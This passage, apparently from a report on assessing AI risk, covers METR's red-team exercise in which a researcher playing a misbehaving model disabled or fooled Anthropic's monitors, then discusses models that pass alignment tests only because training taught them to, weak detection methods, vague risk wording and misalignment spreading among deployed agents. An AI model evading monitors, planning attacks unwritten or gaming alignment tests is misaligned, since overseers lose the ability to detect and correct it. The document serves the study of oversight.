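METR also tested Anthropic's safeguards by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, according to METR (2026), but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. That conclusion depends on models needing to write their plans down, so it should no longer hold once a model can plan an attack without doing so.

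### The risk of false comfort

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to confidently bound the risk even over a period of months. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass that test. In that case, 10,000 trials without a failure would give a precise bound on the failure rate in the test, but not on the risk that the model would undermine human control.

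Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose the methods report low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be only 86% sure after reading a low-risk report. Testers could make such a report more convincing by planting known faults in a model and publishing how many the methods found.

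Vague wording can also hide uncertainty. Anthropic describes one kind of misalignment as "unlikely" and some kinds of harm as "likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 10% chance that safeguards fail, for a combined risk of 0.5%, while another might read them as 25% and 40%, for a combined risk of 10%. The National Academies made the same complaint about the terms "low", "medium" and "high". A developer could avoid this problem by publishing a probability range for each term, even if the range is wide.

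Another criticism is that a model's behavior can change after its assessment. Alex Mallen argues that misalignment may spread among AI systems during use and that many risk reports neglect this, according to PulseAugur's *AI risk reports must account for deployment-time misalignment spread*, a machine-written summary of Mallen's post. If so, a developer's safety claim could lose its basis even if the model, tools and instructions stayed the same, because what the agents read and remember would have changed.

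Listing a claim's conditions solves only some of these problems. Outsiders can use the list to check whether an agent has gained internet access or started meeting other agents, which they couldn't do with a claim of "no serious failures". But the list cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing, and people who see a bound of 0.5% may forget the conditions attached to it. METR favours assessing risk periodically rather than once, when a model is released. A developer could apply this by giving the claim an expiry date, perhaps three months ahead, so that it lapses even if nobody has noticed a change.
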